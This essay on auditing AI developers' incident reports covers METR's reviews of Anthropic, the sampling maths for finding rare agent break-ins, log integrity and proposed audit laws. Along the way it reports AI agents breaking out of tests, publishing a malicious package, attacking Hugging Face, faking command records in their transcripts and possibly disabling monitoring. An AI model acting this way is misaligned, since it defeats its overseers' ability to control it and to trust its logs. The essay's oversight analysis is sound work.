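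METR's agreement with Anthropic about its four break-ins is broader. METR can see transcripts from outside the periods of the break-ins, and employees may share confidential information with its investigators. The investigation runs for eight weeks at first, and both sides must agree to any extension, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR as long as it needs. As of early November, METR's list of publications, *Updates*, included no findings from this investigation.

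METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report was much narrower. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal version of that report. The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have guessed.

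| | OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | Anthropic's four break-ins | Anthropic's risk report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the reviewers | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Scope | 18 days set by OpenAI, seven agreed questions | Four incidents, with access to other periods | One section of the report |
| Evidence | About 1,300 transcripts, 1.2 million message-board entries, nine interviews | Transcripts and employees | Anthropic's internal report |
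| What the company withheld | Some details of how the main model was trained and used | Not yet known | Nothing from the review, though it could have blocked it |
| Main finding | Agents cooperated on a large scale and faked some records | None published by early November | Risk low, but evidence inadequate |

Anthropic let METR publish strong criticism even though it had the right to veto the review. This is a good sign, but the public sees only the reviews that companies allow. If a company blocked one and the reviewers had to keep that secret, nobody else would know.

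More access can also mean more redactions. METR saw much more of Anthropic's private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether they mattered to its conclusions. METR could also still disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

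### Finding seven runs among 481 million

None of these reviews tried to count all of a developer's incidents. Tax authorities estimate total noncompliance from random audits, and an auditor could similarly estimate an AI company's incidents from a random sample of its logs. Before July, Anthropic generally checked its evaluations afterwards by running automated reviews on a sample of transcripts.

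Anthropic's first three break-ins involved six of 141,006 test runs. If an auditor reads a random 10 percent of the transcripts, or about 14,100, each of the six has a 90 percent chance of being left out. The chance that all six are left out is 0.9 to the sixth power, or 53 percent, so the auditor has a 47 percent chance of seeing at least one. Raising that chance to 95 percent would require reading about 39 percent of the transcripts, or about 55,000.

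Even that overstates how well the sample works, because four of the six runs belonged to the same incident. A 10 percent sample has a 34 percent chance of including at least one of those four runs. It has only a 10 percent chance of including the single run in which Mythos 5 published its malicious package, the incident that worried Anthropic most. The chance of including a run from each of the three incidents is about 1 in 290.

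Checking is far harder when nobody knows which tests to look at. Anthropic's later search covered about 481 million transcripts and found seven runs that involved break-ins. A random sample of one million transcripts would have had a 1.4 percent chance of including at least one of them. At five minutes per transcript, one person would need about 42 years of full-time work to read that sample.

Random sampling works for tax because mistakes are common. In Britain's random audits, 36 percent of taxpayers had underpaid, so an examiner who checks a hundred taxpayers can expect to find about 36 who underpaid. When events are very rare, a sample that contains none of them proves little. If 28 of Anthropic's 141,006 test runs had involved break-ins, a random 10 percent sample would have missed all 28 about one time in 20.

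An automated scan can cover every transcript instead. The first stage of Anthropic's scan, a filter for signs of internet access, raised the concentration of break-ins from about one in 69 million to one in 1.3 million. Break-ins were still far too rare for people to find by sampling, so the second stage had to be automated too.

Someone then has to check the scan. An auditor could hide 100 realistic fake incidents among the real transcripts without telling the team that runs the scan. If the scan found all 100, the auditor could be about 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 3 percent of incidents like those. This test would work much like the back-checks on pollution readings in Gujarat. Its weakness is that a new kind of misbehavior may look nothing like the fakes.

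Auditors should also examine the alarms that staff dismissed. At OpenAI, a test set off an alarm two weeks before the attack, and the people on call decided to let the test continue. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flaws in its training environments as false alarms. Mistakes should be much more common among dismissed alarms than among all transcripts, which makes random sampling useful. If staff wrongly dismissed 2 percent of the alarms in this group, a random sample of 150 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one mistake.

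Checking a developer's report depends on the developer having kept its logs. Anthropic found its January break-in in August, and could not have done so if it had deleted transcripts after 90 days. The logs also have to be accurate, and the July agents tried hard to change theirs. Wijk and colleagues found faked records of commands in about 7 percent of the transcripts they studied. The fakes the researchers noticed were small and obvious tests, but the agents had developed a way to run one command while the transcript showed another.

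Developers should store logs where the model under test can't reach them, and keep separate records of network traffic. If an agent fakes a command in its transcript, the network records may still show what data it actually sent. METR argued in October that companies should protect the tools that record models' behavior as carefully as other critical security systems.

The AI models that read the logs can also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. It made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and it often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no sign that it had lied but were not confident they would have noticed. Using models from several developers would reduce this risk, though a company may not want a competitor's model to read its internal logs.

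### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that each frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, with duties that would include reporting incidents. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work on these terms. Anthropic provides six METR employees with equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. But it can't veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

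This clearly improves on the October review. People who work inside a company can notice things that nobody thought to include in a report, and hear about an incident while the logs still exist. They can also test the monitoring directly. METR and Redwood employees spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's list of publications.

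SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. SE Gyges points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, although Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those companies' employees.

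METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report suggests these ties haven't silenced it, and METR took no payment for the OpenAI investigation. The objection about authority is harder to answer. A reviewer that can lose its access has a reason to avoid some disputes with the developer, however honest its staff are. Legal powers aren't enough either. In 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed, but had not made the bank fix them fast enough.

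Voluntary access also leaves out companies that decline to take part. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined an earlier pilot assessment, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but a developer with more to hide could have refused.

### Audits that developers can't refuse

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, six House members from both parties introduced a federal bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models, Reuters (2026) reported. The Department of Commerce would accredit the auditors.

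Accreditation keeps out incompetent auditors but doesn't make the rest independent, as Gujarat's certified pollution auditors showed. A stronger law would let the regulator assign auditors and pay them from a fund that all developers contribute to. New York already plans to charge large developers to fund its new AI office, so it has a way to collect the money.

Auditors would also need the right to choose which records they see. After the Hugging Face attack, METR called for outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models involved and analyze their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. At OpenAI, the reviewers couldn't run the main model or search the company's systems themselves, and had to ask for each dataset.

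Congress can demand answers without a new law. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack before a planned subcommittee investigation. Such inquiries can be thorough, but they start only once an incident is public.

The largest developers seem able to afford audits. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing on OpenAI's models in six days. That is less than 0.1 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that SB 53 counts as a large developer, and a routine audit could probably use less. A start-up with little revenue might struggle to pay that much, so a law could vary the fee by revenue.

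Finding enough qualified people may be harder. METR took part in all three reviews in the table and now also has staff inside Anthropic. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so money is probably not its main constraint. Anthropic is also working with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture has far more staff, but its commercial partnership with Anthropic makes it a less independent auditor.

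Experts also move between the organizations involved. *Trust but Verify*, the guide to implementing SB 53, notes that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined Cal OES, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves don't mean their advice was biased, and Cal OES needs their expertise. But the field is so small that banning auditors who have ever had ties to a developer would leave very few. It would be more practical to require auditors to disclose their ties and to wait a year or two before joining a company they audited.

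Each additional auditor gives attackers another way to steal a developer's secrets. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents of its own. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The risk is lower when auditors work on the developer's own equipment, as METR's team does at Anthropic. Public reports could leave out details that would help competitors, as long as a regulator receives the full version in confidence.

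### A duty to watch unreleased models

In August, OpenAI asked California to expand SB 53 to make developers monitor models for potential serious incidents before release, during training and evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Eighteen days earlier, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of agent hacks.

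A duty to monitor would reduce the advantage a company gets from not looking for incidents. But OpenAI's definition of a serious incident covers only conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would qualify, but the takeover of the German wiki probably wouldn't, because anyone could edit the site. The definition also wouldn't cover a model that disabled monitoring inside its own developer's network, where outsiders are least likely to notice.

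Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend California's "trust but verify" approach because they think AI changes too quickly for detailed rules. They acknowledge that California still needs more organizations able to assess AI systems, and that it must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

So far, California has mostly trusted developers' reports rather than verified them. Officials can read what a developer sends, but SB 53 gives Cal OES no routine way to compare a report with the developer's logs, and if a developer reports nothing, Cal OES has nothing to compare. The state could start with a modest amendment requiring developers to keep logs of internal tests and let an assigned auditor search them. The auditor could then check a developer that had reported nothing as easily as one that had reported ten incidents.
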